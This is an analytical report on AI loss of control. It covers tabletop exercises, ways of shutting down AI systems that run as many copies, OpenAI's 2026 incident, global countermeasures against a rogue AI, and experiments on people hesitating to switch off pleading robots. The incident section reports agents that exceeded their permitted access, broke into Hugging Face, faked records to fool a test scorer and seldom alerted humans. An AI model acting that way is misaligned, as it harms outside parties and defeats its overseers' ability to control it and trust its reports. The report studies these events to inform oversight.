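Events in 2026 made part of the scenario less far-fetched. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. That gap is close to the week between the exercise's two turns, although OpenAI could examine its own systems. Stuart Russell told the newspaper's conference in November that such events were so far "occurring in cyberspace". An attack through robots on the streets of Los Angeles remains hypothetical.

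### Similar exercises in 2026

RAND has since run many more games, but none that it published in 2026 appears to repeat this one directly. The closest is *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. Its scenarios include "Cyber Surprise" and "Remote Control", but not "Robot Insurgency".

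*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The players knew that criminals were misusing the model but still spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, so faster attribution alone would not have solved their problem. They wanted governments to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis.

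RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games about a Chinese influence campaign that led to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Attribution was slow again, and players concluded that hostile messages succeeded because their audiences already distrusted the government and AI companies. The same distrust would make it harder to persuade people to leave robots alone or switch them off.

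AI companies are also holding exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, citing Axios, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have worked through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts power, water or banking. One concern was how to educate Congress after a major incident. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable.

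*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) outlines the kind of written plan the RAND players asked for. It proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidental losses of control and gradually stronger measures against an AI that works against its operators. Responders would still have to work out which kind of incident they faced, as the players did. A circuit breaker that trips in both cases could give them more time to do so.

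## Shutting down AI software that runs in many copies

Smashing a delivery robot with a hammer will stop it, but may not harm the AI that was steering it, because the robot may get its plans over the network from a computer in a data centre. Even if the AI runs on board, the maker will have another copy.

A trained AI model consists of stored numbers called weights. To use the model, a computer loads the weights into memory and starts a process, which is a running program. People can copy the weights like any other file and run them on many computers at once. A single running copy can also power many agents, each with its own task and record of what it has done. If forty delivery robots run on one model, destroying one robot does not stop the other thirty-nine or damage the model.

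Copying an AI's weights takes time, which gives defenders a chance to interrupt it. If the weights fill one terabyte, sending them out of the building would take about 2 hours 13 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, and more than nine days over one of ten megabits per second. Whoever received the copy would also need powerful computers to run it.

Once copies have spread, finding most of them is not enough. If searchers find each of *n* copies with probability *q*, and each search succeeds or fails independently, the chance of finding them all is:

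P = *q*ⁿ

If searchers have a 99% chance of finding each of 100 copies, their chance of finding all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so they would probably miss at least one. Real failures are less random, since people are most likely to overlook a copy that hardly anyone uses.

### Stopping, cutting off and deleting

The people responsible for an AI system can act against the running process, its access to other systems, the building it runs in or its weights.

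| Measure | What it does | What can survive it | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the process | Ends the agents that are running | The weights, and anything the agents left on other machines | Yes, by starting it again, though unsaved work is lost |
| Revoke its access | Makes its passwords and keys useless | The agents, which may hold other keys | Yes, by issuing new keys |
| Isolate the data centre | Cuts its network connections | Everything running inside, and copies elsewhere | Yes, by reconnecting it |
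| Delete the weights | Removes the stored model | Processes that have already loaded it, and copies elsewhere | Not once every copy is gone |

Stopping the process is the natural first step, because it ends the agents' actions and destroys little. But later agents can use what the stopped ones leave behind. According to OpenAI, this happened at the company on 19 July 2026, when agents running on one model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service.

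Revoking access cannot bring back data that an agent has already taken, and it locks out everyone else who uses the same key. Isolating a data centre interrupts every other customer's work, but it helps when nobody knows which processes are dangerous.

Deletion is permanent only if it removes every copy of the model. A developer could later train a similar model, at great expense, but probably not an identical one. Deletion also doesn't change other models that were trained on the deleted model's output and may have picked up its behaviour.

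A developer can also lock the weights by encrypting them and restricting who holds the key. The lock can be undone as long as the key exists. Destroying the only key would amount to deleting every copy encrypted with it.

### How OpenAI traced an attack to its own agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone in isolated test environments, but some reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off for the tests.

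The account of what staff noticed, and when, comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the agents' actions, almost entirely those between 7 and 13 July, and does not check OpenAI's account of how it responded.

OpenAI had a chance to prevent the attack two weeks before it happened. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw the agents passing messages to one another, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They may have thought that such activity was to be expected from agents in a hacking test.

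Late on 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed an internal service. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It blocked the weaknesses it knew about, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC that night.

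Restarting the agents was the worst decision in the sequence. OpenAI had closed one hole, but the agents kept looking for others, so this was much like restarting a robot whose own software planned to disobey. The leaders of incident response had not realised that the agents were working together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

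Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data.

Another alert went off at OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents extended their control over OpenAI's own research systems, and one completed its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

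Nobody had connected the incident with Hugging Face until 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents used for storage. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the outside account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation. If the responders had wiped the account without keeping the files, they might have missed the link.

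OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Over ten days it halted more and more of its own work:

- *19 July*: it stopped the active ExploitGym runs.
- *20 July*: it blocked ExploitGym from starting anywhere, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and cut the test environment's outgoing connections.
- *By 23 July*: it reported that it had shut down all work using the research model's family, and locked the weights.
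- *25 July*: it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.
- *29 July*: it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from the same family, which it had only just identified.

OpenAI has been more careful about restarting than it was on 7 July. It now approves work with the affected models case by case, restricts network access and monitors the work more closely. ExploitGym was still disabled when OpenAI published its report, and even lower-risk cybersecurity tests needed fresh approval.

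OpenAI now also expects the teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule is sensible because a needless pause does far less harm than a missed attack, which is also why a base should sound an alarm early. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert, similar to the heartbeat on a robot's wireless stop.

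OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It may be right, but this is the company's own estimate of how its new system would have handled an event it has already studied. An alert also does not ensure that staff will stop a run, since the responders on 27 June received one and let the run continue.

### Was it a mutiny?

METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

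To resemble a mutiny, the attack would have to involve agents that disobeyed together and intended to override lawful authority.

The agents certainly acted together. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. The messages also changed what individual agents did. For example, one agent asked the others for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another vetoed it because it would manipulate a real person.

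They also disobeyed, although some of their orders were impossible to follow. Each task told the agent to break into a program through one particular flaw, and some of those flaws could not be exploited. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task could still have respected the limits and reported failure. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it did not have permission to attack outside systems, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

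METR read the agents' reasoning and found that they often recognised that the activity was out of bounds. In about 1,300 transcripts, it found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human. Fortune (2026) had reported earlier, in July, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", based on Hugging Face's own review, in which an employee said that the agent had not been trying to break things.

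There is much less evidence that the agents intended to override authority. Both METR's and OpenAI's accounts suggest they were trying to cheat on a test. According to METR, they mainly hoped to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 cited an interest in the scorer as one of their reasons, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. OpenAI puts more weight on a search for ready-made answers.

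The agents went to great lengths to do it, including faking parts of their own records. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They meant the faked records for the scorer. Some agents agreed to end their own runs early to gather information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to escape human control and survive.

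If army recruits broke into an office together to find out how an instructor marks their exam, they would be in serious trouble, but few people would call it a mutiny. If knowingly breaking a rule always counted as overriding the authority behind it, any two soldiers who sneaked out of barracks would be mutineers, and the word would lose its distinct meaning. "Rogue" is the better word for the agents, because they chose to do something OpenAI had not authorised, and no fault or hijacker was controlling them.

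The evidence about motive is weaker than the evidence about numbers. METR had far too many transcripts to read, so it used AI agents to sort them and had no time to check in detail how they classified motives. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, so their summaries may be too charitable.

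The attack also depended less on its leaders than a human mutiny does. One agent organised much of the early work on cheating, and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. By the morning of 12 July, the runs of all the main coordinators METR had identified in the attack were over, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. A day later another agent was coordinating work. Agents that run on the same weights have the same abilities, so almost any of them can take over. Stopping only the ringleaders would have given OpenAI some time to respond.

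### What became of the models

OpenAI moved the saved versions of the research model to restricted storage, removed copies from the places where researchers had used them, and began changing the encryption keys. It told METR that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. OpenAI did not report deleting it. In a separate case that OpenAI described on 20 July, it paused a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

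Both cases come from one company, so they do not show what other developers did with models that misbehaved in 2026. Outsiders would also struggle to verify a deletion, because a company that announced one could still have a backup.

The main reason to keep a locked model's weights is that investigators can go on studying the model, though some people would also keep them for the model's own sake. But METR could not run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had already locked it away, even from its own researchers, so METR had to infer the model's tendencies from records of what it had done. Keeping the weights also carries risks, since somebody could steal them or a future manager could decide to unlock them. Keeping them is the better choice while important questions remain open, but much of the benefit is lost if nobody may test the model.

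### Three last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide

OpenAI could stop its agents because the models ran on computers it controlled. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) considers a much worse, hypothetical case in which an AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens a catastrophe. The officials in the robot-insurgency exercise wanted to counterattack in such a situation but did not know how. Vermeer examines three methods the United States might be able to use quickly and without other countries' help.

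#### An electromagnetic pulse

The United States would explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its strongest the field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so a piece of metal one centimetre long would pick up:

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V

That could permanently damage small electronic components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, which would leave 50 volts. Large data centres may well have this sort of protection. Without setting off a real pulse, nobody can know how much equipment would fail.

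The strongest fields also cover a small area. Vermeer estimates, from a chart in a 2010 study, that one explosion would produce at least three-quarters of the maximum field over about 100,000 km². To cover a tenth of the world's 150 million km² of land would take:

0.1 × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions

These would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. An AI with backups, or with robots shielded against the pulse, might keep running.

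The pulse would harm people more than the AI. It could wreck power grids, which would deprive the AI of electricity but also cut off homes, hospitals and water pumps. It might destroy the computers and telephones that people would need to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer doubts the option is viable, and points out that authorities who know where the AI is running could cut the power to that data centre or region instead.

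#### A global internet shutdown

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to work together, but it would not remove the AI from computers it was already on.

One approach would be to disrupt internet routing. Networks constantly exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. The United States would need to control nearly all of those companies at once, and many are foreign. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

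Another approach would be to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Vermeer thinks this may be the more practical option because nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers have their headquarters in the United States. Many computers keep copies of the records, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. However, names exist for people's convenience, and an AI could store the numerical addresses and connect without using names, so the shutdown might hinder people more than the AI.

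Governments could also disconnect network equipment. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and the most important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still connect some of the AI's copies, though more slowly.

An unprepared shutdown would disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run factories and utilities. People would then have to find and remove every copy of the AI without using the internet to organise the search.

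#### AI sent against the rogue system

Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI, neither of which exists in the form he has in mind. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and remove them.

The vermin would miss any computer the rogue AI had learned to defend against them. They would also slow down computers that people depend on, including ones the rogue AI had never reached. Ideally, people could turn the vermin off with a kill switch after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

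A hunter would do less damage if it worked, but it might need so much independence to beat an adaptable opponent that people could lose control of it too. Tight restrictions might make it too weak to win. Vermeer suggests that computing power could make up for the restrictions, since people could give the hunter whole data centres while the rogue AI would have only what it could steal. That advantage would shrink if the rogue AI had taken over data centres too.

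He considers specialised AI the most likely of the three methods to work, though still highly speculative. This seems right, because it is the only one that targets the AI rather than infrastructure that people also use. But it is also the least understood of the three, so any flaws are less likely to have been found.

Vermeer suggests using the methods in layers, starting with specialised AI, then restricting the internet, and using the pulse last. The order matters because each layer can disable the one before it. The specialised AI could not reach the remaining copies once the internet was down, and a pulse might destroy the data centres it ran on.

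He concludes that existing methods would probably not work and that preventing such a crisis is therefore essential. He also wants governments to plan together in advance, so that each could act locally instead of one country acting against the whole world. Cutting the power to particular data centres would do far less harm than any of the three global methods, but it requires knowing where the copies are. OpenAI had only its own systems to search, yet it found another checkpoint six days after reporting the whole model family shut down.

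## Why people hesitate to switch off or break a robot

An off switch only works if someone uses it. Since 2007, researchers have tested whether people will switch off or smash a robot when told to. Most people did, but many were slow. In two studies where the robot asked to stay on, about a third of the people who heard the request left the robot running.

### Robots that ask to stay on

The iCat is a talking robot cat, 38 cm tall, with a face that can look happy or sad. *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which volunteers played a code-breaking game with it for eight minutes. The cat's suggestions were either clever or useless, and its manner was either polite or pushy. The volunteers had read beforehand that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. An experimenter then told them by walkie-talkie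 to turn it off with a dial. The cat immediately began to plead, and its speech slowed as the dial turned.

The analysis excludes 11 of the 49 volunteers, mainly because a software error had given the first seven the same puzzle several times. The other 38 all switched the cat off. Those who had played with the clever, polite cat took 34.5 seconds on average, and those with the useless, pushy one took 11.8. Turning the dial took only a second or two. KAZU (2013), a public radio station in California, described a woman who told the cat "Yes. No. I will switch you off!" but left it on, at least for a while.

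The average of 34.5 seconds is uncertain because only eight people played with the clever, polite cat, and their times varied so much that the true average could plausibly be anywhere between about 15 and 54 seconds. The cat pleaded with everyone in the experiment, so the results can't show whether pleading makes a difference.

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested that in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*. They recruited 89 participants and could analyse data from 85. Each participant spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week together and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A voice over the loudspeakers then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao said "Please do not switch me off!" to about half of them and added that it was scared of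 the dark.

Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left Nao on. Only 1 of the other 42 did. When asked why, eight of these 14 people said they felt sorry for the robot, and six did not want to act against its will. Three pointed out that they had been given a choice, two were curious whether Nao would carry on talking, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection. (Some gave more than one reason.)

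The people who did switch Nao off took 10.0 seconds on average after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. The delay was longest when Nao had been businesslike before the plea, averaging 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 when Nao had been chatty and told jokes. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that a sudden emotional outburst from a businesslike machine confused people, which seems plausible. But times in the businesslike group varied enormously, so a few very slow people may account for much of the difference. People who already disliked robots took about as long whether or not Nao pleaded.

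The switch was also hard to use. Of the 71 people who tried to turn Nao off, 35 needed more than one attempt and 11 needed help from the experimenter. They had to hold the button down, because a short press only made Nao give a status report. In an emergency, this difficulty could matter more than Nao's plea.

Switching the robot off was optional in that study, so the people who left it on weren't disobeying anyone. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, by Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), an experimenter told 106 people at the start to turn the robot off at the end, but when the time came the robot asked them not to. A third left it on. People with positive attitudes to robots were more likely to do so, as were people the request had made tense. Participants who had been in charge of the robot during the task rejected its request faster. But according to Őrsi's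 doctoral thesis, *Ember-robot interakciók egyes pszichológiai aspektusai*, even the quickest group hesitated for about 8 seconds on average.

| Study | What people were told | Did the robot plead? | Left it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues, robot cat | Switch it off now | Yes | 0 of 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | You may switch it off | Yes | 13 of 43 (30%) |
| Horstmann and colleagues | You may switch it off | No | 1 of 42 (2%) |
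| Őrsi and colleagues | Switch it off when you finish | Yes | 33% of 106 |

The first row doesn't fit with the last. If a third of people normally gave in to a plea, the chance that none of 38 would do so is (2/3)³⁸, or about one in five million, so luck doesn't explain the difference. Timing may explain it, because the people with the cat heard the order seconds before the plea, while Őrsi's participants heard it before they started working with the robot. If so, having a supervisor repeat the order would work much better than including a line in the safety briefing. But the robots and the tasks also differed, and none of these experiments varied the timing.

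These experiments also don't show how people would respond to a robot that converses through a language model. In the cat and Nao experiments, a person in another room controlled the robot, which spoke prepared lines. A robot with a language model could answer whatever the person at the switch said and keep arguing for as long as they listened. That might delay people for longer, but those who use chatbots every day may no longer take such lines seriously.

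### Hammers and mallets

People will also break a robot on request, which is more drastic than switching it off. In *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007) gave each of 25 students a torch and a Microbug, a cheap crawling robot that moves towards light. Some of the robots followed the torch well, while others had one light sensor turned down and wandered at random. After three minutes a computer told every student that their robot was not intelligent enough. The experimenter then handed the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot at once, before it passed on its "genes" to the next generation. The experimenter told anyone who hesitated that it was absolutely necessary, and would have given up only after three refusals in a row.

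All 25 robots ended up damaged, most of them badly. Students hit the "stupid" robots 9.6 times on average and the "smart" ones 3.4 times. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that students felt more mercy towards the smart robots, because the videos show both single hard blows and repeated light taps. A student who felt sorry for a robot might have struck it once, hard, to get it over with, while one who wanted to do as little damage as possible might have tapped it many times. The camera failed to record sound, so Bartneck and colleagues could not measure how long anyone hesitated or how often the experimenter had to insist.

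The students' remarks are more informative than the number of blows. One called the robot a "poor boy" and another said "This is inhumane!" Nearly all of them giggled or laughed while hitting the robot. Bartneck and colleagues compare this with the nervous laughter in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter pressed people to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks.

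*Exploring the abuse of robots*, by Bartneck and Hu, describes a version of Milgram's experiment in which participants were told to give electric shocks to a robot instead of a person. According to Horstmann and colleagues, every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the matching experiment with a human. The participants felt uneasy and sorry for the robot, but pressure from an authority overcame their sympathy much more easily than it overcomes sympathy for a person.

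A short text can create some of that sympathy. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, an insect-like toy robot, and then hit it with a mallet. Some first read that the toy was called Frank, that he was friendly and easily distracted, and that his favourite colour was red. Others read that "this object" had got out of the building the week before and had been "behaving oddly ever since". The rest read nothing.

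People who had met Frank waited 5.4 seconds on average before striking, those given the story about the escape waited 6.1, and those given no story waited 3.5. The differences from the no-story group were only just significant, and on one-sided tests, which are easier to pass. People who scored high on a questionnaire about concern for others waited 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 for the rest. This suggests that the delay came from sympathy rather than, for example, worry about breaking something expensive.

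The escape story is the closest any of these experiments comes to a robot out of control, although the robot was still a toy a few centimetres long. People were no quicker to hit it with the mallet than to hit Frank, even though we might expect them to be more willing to hit a machine that wanders off and then acts strangely.

Stories clearly lengthened people's hesitation only when the toy lay still (6.5 seconds with a story, 2.6 without). When it moved, the times were 5.1 and 4.4 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. Darling and colleagues suspect that the movement put off people who dislike insects, or that it was too simple to match the story. A robot that someone urgently needs to stop will usually be moving, so the result for the moving toy is more relevant here.

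### A machine that seems to die

Switching off a robot can upset people even if they haven't heard it plead or read a story about it. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) used an industrial robot arm with no face or voice. It leaned over and seemed to watch while 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes. A researcher then asked each student to press the power switch so that the arm would not overheat. For half of the students, all the motors went off at once and the arm collapsed, while for the others it slowly folded itself up before the power went off.

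Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse described it in negative terms, mostly related to death, such as "It looked like it was dying". Of the 20 who saw it fold up, 3 described it negatively, and most of the others said it had gone to sleep or returned to its place. The collapse was in effect a category 0 stop, and the folding a category 1 stop. A category 1 stop keeps a humanoid from falling on someone, and these responses suggest it may also be less upsetting for the person who presses the button.

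A gentle shutdown might make it harder for people to switch the robot off the next time. The students rated the folding arm as more likeable and more intelligent, and in another study people took longest to switch off the robot cat when it was clever and polite. Oberlender and Erel did not time anyone or ask them to switch the arm off a second time, so we don't know whether this happens.

People also grieve for robots that others have destroyed. After vandals wrecked hitchBOT, a talking robot that hitched lifts from strangers, people on Twitter wrote of its "death" and said someone had "murdered" it. Oberlender and Erel also cite interviews in which robot owners called repairs "treatment" and "hospitalization", and note that some companies offer funerals for robots they can't repair. This is good evidence that people become attached to robots, but a person can mourn a robot and still switch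 it off when it is about to hurt someone.

### Soldiers and their bomb-disposal robots

Bomb-disposal teams regularly send robots to places where they may be blown up, so sympathy for a robot could get people killed. For her 2013 doctoral dissertation, *The Quiet Professional*, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they used every day. She told University of Washington Magazine, in *soldiers robots share a bond researcher says*, that all of them clearly defined the robot as a tool, "yet they still struggled with how to interact with it".

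Armstrong, in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, asks whether a soldier might care too much about a robot to send it into danger. The soldiers told Carpenter in interviews that their feelings did not affect their work, although some were angry or sad when they lost a robot. They may well be right, but interviews can't settle the question, because a soldier who had held a robot back for a few seconds might not have noticed, or might not have wanted to say so.

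The best-known story of this kind comes from a 2007 Washington Post article by Joel Garreau. The robot designer Mark Tilden told him about a test in Arizona of a mine-clearing robot shaped like a stick insect. It lost a leg each time it set off a mine and kept crawling on the rest, until the colonel in charge could not bear to watch and stopped the test as inhumane. The story rests on Tilden's recollection, and the colonel is not named. The colonel's sympathy also led him to stop using the robot, which is a different problem from being unable to switch one off.

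### How far this applies to an emergency

The delays in these experiments are a poor guide to how long people would hesitate in an emergency, because the participants had no reason to hurry. The robots were harmless, the participants were safe, and nothing got worse while they decided. The plea in the Nao experiment added 5.3 seconds on average, enough time for a delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s to travel 8 metres, but it would be a mistake to plan for that distance.

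In real incidents, sympathy seems to have done little to delay people. As far as anyone can tell, the restaurant staff in Cupertino and the engineers in Beijing were delayed because they couldn't find or reach a working switch. No one has suggested that OpenAI's responders let the test run continue in June 2026 out of sympathy for the agents.

Sympathy would probably delay people less when a robot is dangerous, but they may then hesitate because they are afraid to go near it, unsure whether it is really malfunctioning, or worried about who will pay if they break it. Participants in the laboratory experiments had almost none of these concerns. They also had an experimenter to tell them what to do, or at least what was allowed, whereas a bystander on a riverbank has to decide alone.

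I expect the laboratory results to hold best for a robot that people know well and that doesn't look dangerous, such as a care robot that has begun giving out the wrong pills. It talks, its owner is fond of it, and the harm is slow and hard to see. A hijacker could also exploit people's hesitation. Playing one recorded sentence would be a very easy way to gain time if it made even a few people leave the robot running.

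Whether people *should* hesitate is a separate, moral question. Bartneck's view is that "the robots of today do not care", as quoted in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*.

### What a study of a dangerous robot would need to measure

Researchers can't put volunteers in real danger, but they can have a robot threaten something else. Suppose an arm that has been stacking glasses starts to push them off the table one at a time. The longer a volunteer takes to stop it, the more glasses break, and the researchers can count them. They would have to check afterwards that the volunteers believed the arm had really gone wrong.

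Timing should start when the first glass moves, not when somebody gives an order. Video could then show how long people take to notice the problem, to decide, to reach the switch and to make it work. Only the time taken to decide counts as hesitation here. A single total would not distinguish a person who pitied the robot from one who pressed the button too briefly, as many of Nao's users may have done.

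Studies of hesitation should account more carefully for people who never switch off or break the robot. Horstmann and colleagues left them out of the average delay, which makes the robot's plea look less effective than it was. Darling and colleagues counted each refusal as one second longer than the longest delay they had measured, and did not report how many people refused. Reporting the share of robots still running after each second would be better because it includes everyone.

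An experiment on this hesitation needs a plain conveyor belt that breaks glasses at the same rate as the robot, to show whether people are slow to stop robots in particular or machines in general. It also needs a robot that makes a meaningless noise instead of pleading, to show whether people respond to the words or only to the surprise. Some of the robots should look alarming but work properly, because otherwise a person who stops every robot would get a perfect score. Trained staff should take part as well as students, because staff are the people most likely to be standing next to the machine.

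All this takes far more people than the early experiments had. Suppose 2% of people fail to stop a silent robot in time, and a plea raises that to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, each group needs roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.02)² ≈ 98 people

The robot cat experiment had between 8 and 11 people in each group.

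## Whether destroying a robot can be wrong

Destroying a robot could be wrong because it might harm bystanders or the owner, be bad for the person who does it, or wrong the robot itself. Only the last objection depends on whether the robot has moral status, that is, whether for the robot's own sake there are moral limits on how people may treat it.

### The people who could be harmed

Harm to bystanders and owners is the easiest to establish. A smashed battery can catch fire, and an owner may lose a machine that cost as much as a car. Destroying a robot can also harm people who relied on it, such as a patient it reminded to take her pills. These harms matter even if the law allows the destruction and the robot is not conscious.

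The idea that destroying robots harms the people who do it is more speculative. Immanuel Kant thought that people have no direct duties to animals, but that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards other people. Cruelty to robots that scream or plead could have the same effect. In the experiments with hammers and mallets, researchers recorded pity and nervous laughter but did not check whether anyone treated people worse afterwards. If the effect exists, it is probably stronger in someone who torments a robot for fun than in a guard who breaks one to clear a fire exit.

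In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson compares abusing a robot to abusing a car or a piano, because both waste something useful. She notes that people disapprove of taking a sledgehammer to a rare car, though no law forbids it. She worries more about the harm people do to each other by treating robots as persons. They spend limited time and affection on machines, and companies and armies can blame their own decisions on machines.

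### Whether the robot itself could be wronged

By "slaves", Bryson means servants that people own, and she does not think a servant has to be a person. She argues that a robot cannot be frustrated unless someone gives it goals it can't reach, and cannot mind frustration unless someone programs it to. Builders can therefore make robots to which nobody owes anything, and she thinks they have a duty to do so. In her view, they should mass-produce a robot's body and continuously back up its memory somewhere else, so that nobody would hesitate to save a human instead of a robot from a fire.

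This is a rule for builders, and it doesn't settle what a guard should do about a robot that somebody has built anyway. Bryson agrees that nobody should own a moral subject, and concludes in *Clones should not be slaves* (2015) that nobody should manufacture one. Her premise that people determine a robot's goals is less secure than it was in 2010, because developers now train many systems instead of programming each behaviour. For example, nobody at OpenAI gave its agents the goal of breaking into Hugging Face.

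John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being with moral status, people should give it the same status. He accepts that moral status may ultimately depend on something internal, such as the capacity to feel pain. But nobody can observe another being's pain directly, so people have to infer it from behaviour, whether in a human, a dog or a robot.

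Danaher asks readers to imagine learning that their spouse of twenty years is a silicon-based alien. It would be cruel to decide that the spouse no longer mattered, so material alone can't determine moral status. If a robot met his standard, people might have a duty not to damage it, erase its memories or even switch it off without an overriding reason. The standard might be low, since many people think chickens and mice have some moral status.

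Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, replies that a robot's design and internal workings are evidence too, alongside its behaviour. People conclude that a yelping dog is in pain because pain best explains the yelp. When a robot yelps, the best explanation may be that its designer wanted it to. The robot cat that begged volunteers not to switch it off was reciting prepared lines, and anyone who knew this had a good reason to discount the begging.

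Danaher answers that further observation exposes a fake. If a friend limps into your office and you see them running the next day, you stop believing that their leg is sore. Observation would expose the robot cat, which would soon run out of things to say, but it works less well for a robot whose language model has learned from millions of human descriptions of pain, because that robot can keep responding convincingly for as long as anyone tests it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem. Smids's view is more convincing for such robots, although their inner workings are also hard to interpret.

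Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza make a case that does not rely on how a robot behaves. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue as follows:

1. If two beings deserve different moral consideration, there must be some relevant difference between them.
2. Some possible AIs do not differ from humans in any relevant way.
3. Therefore, some possible AIs deserve moral consideration similar to that of humans.

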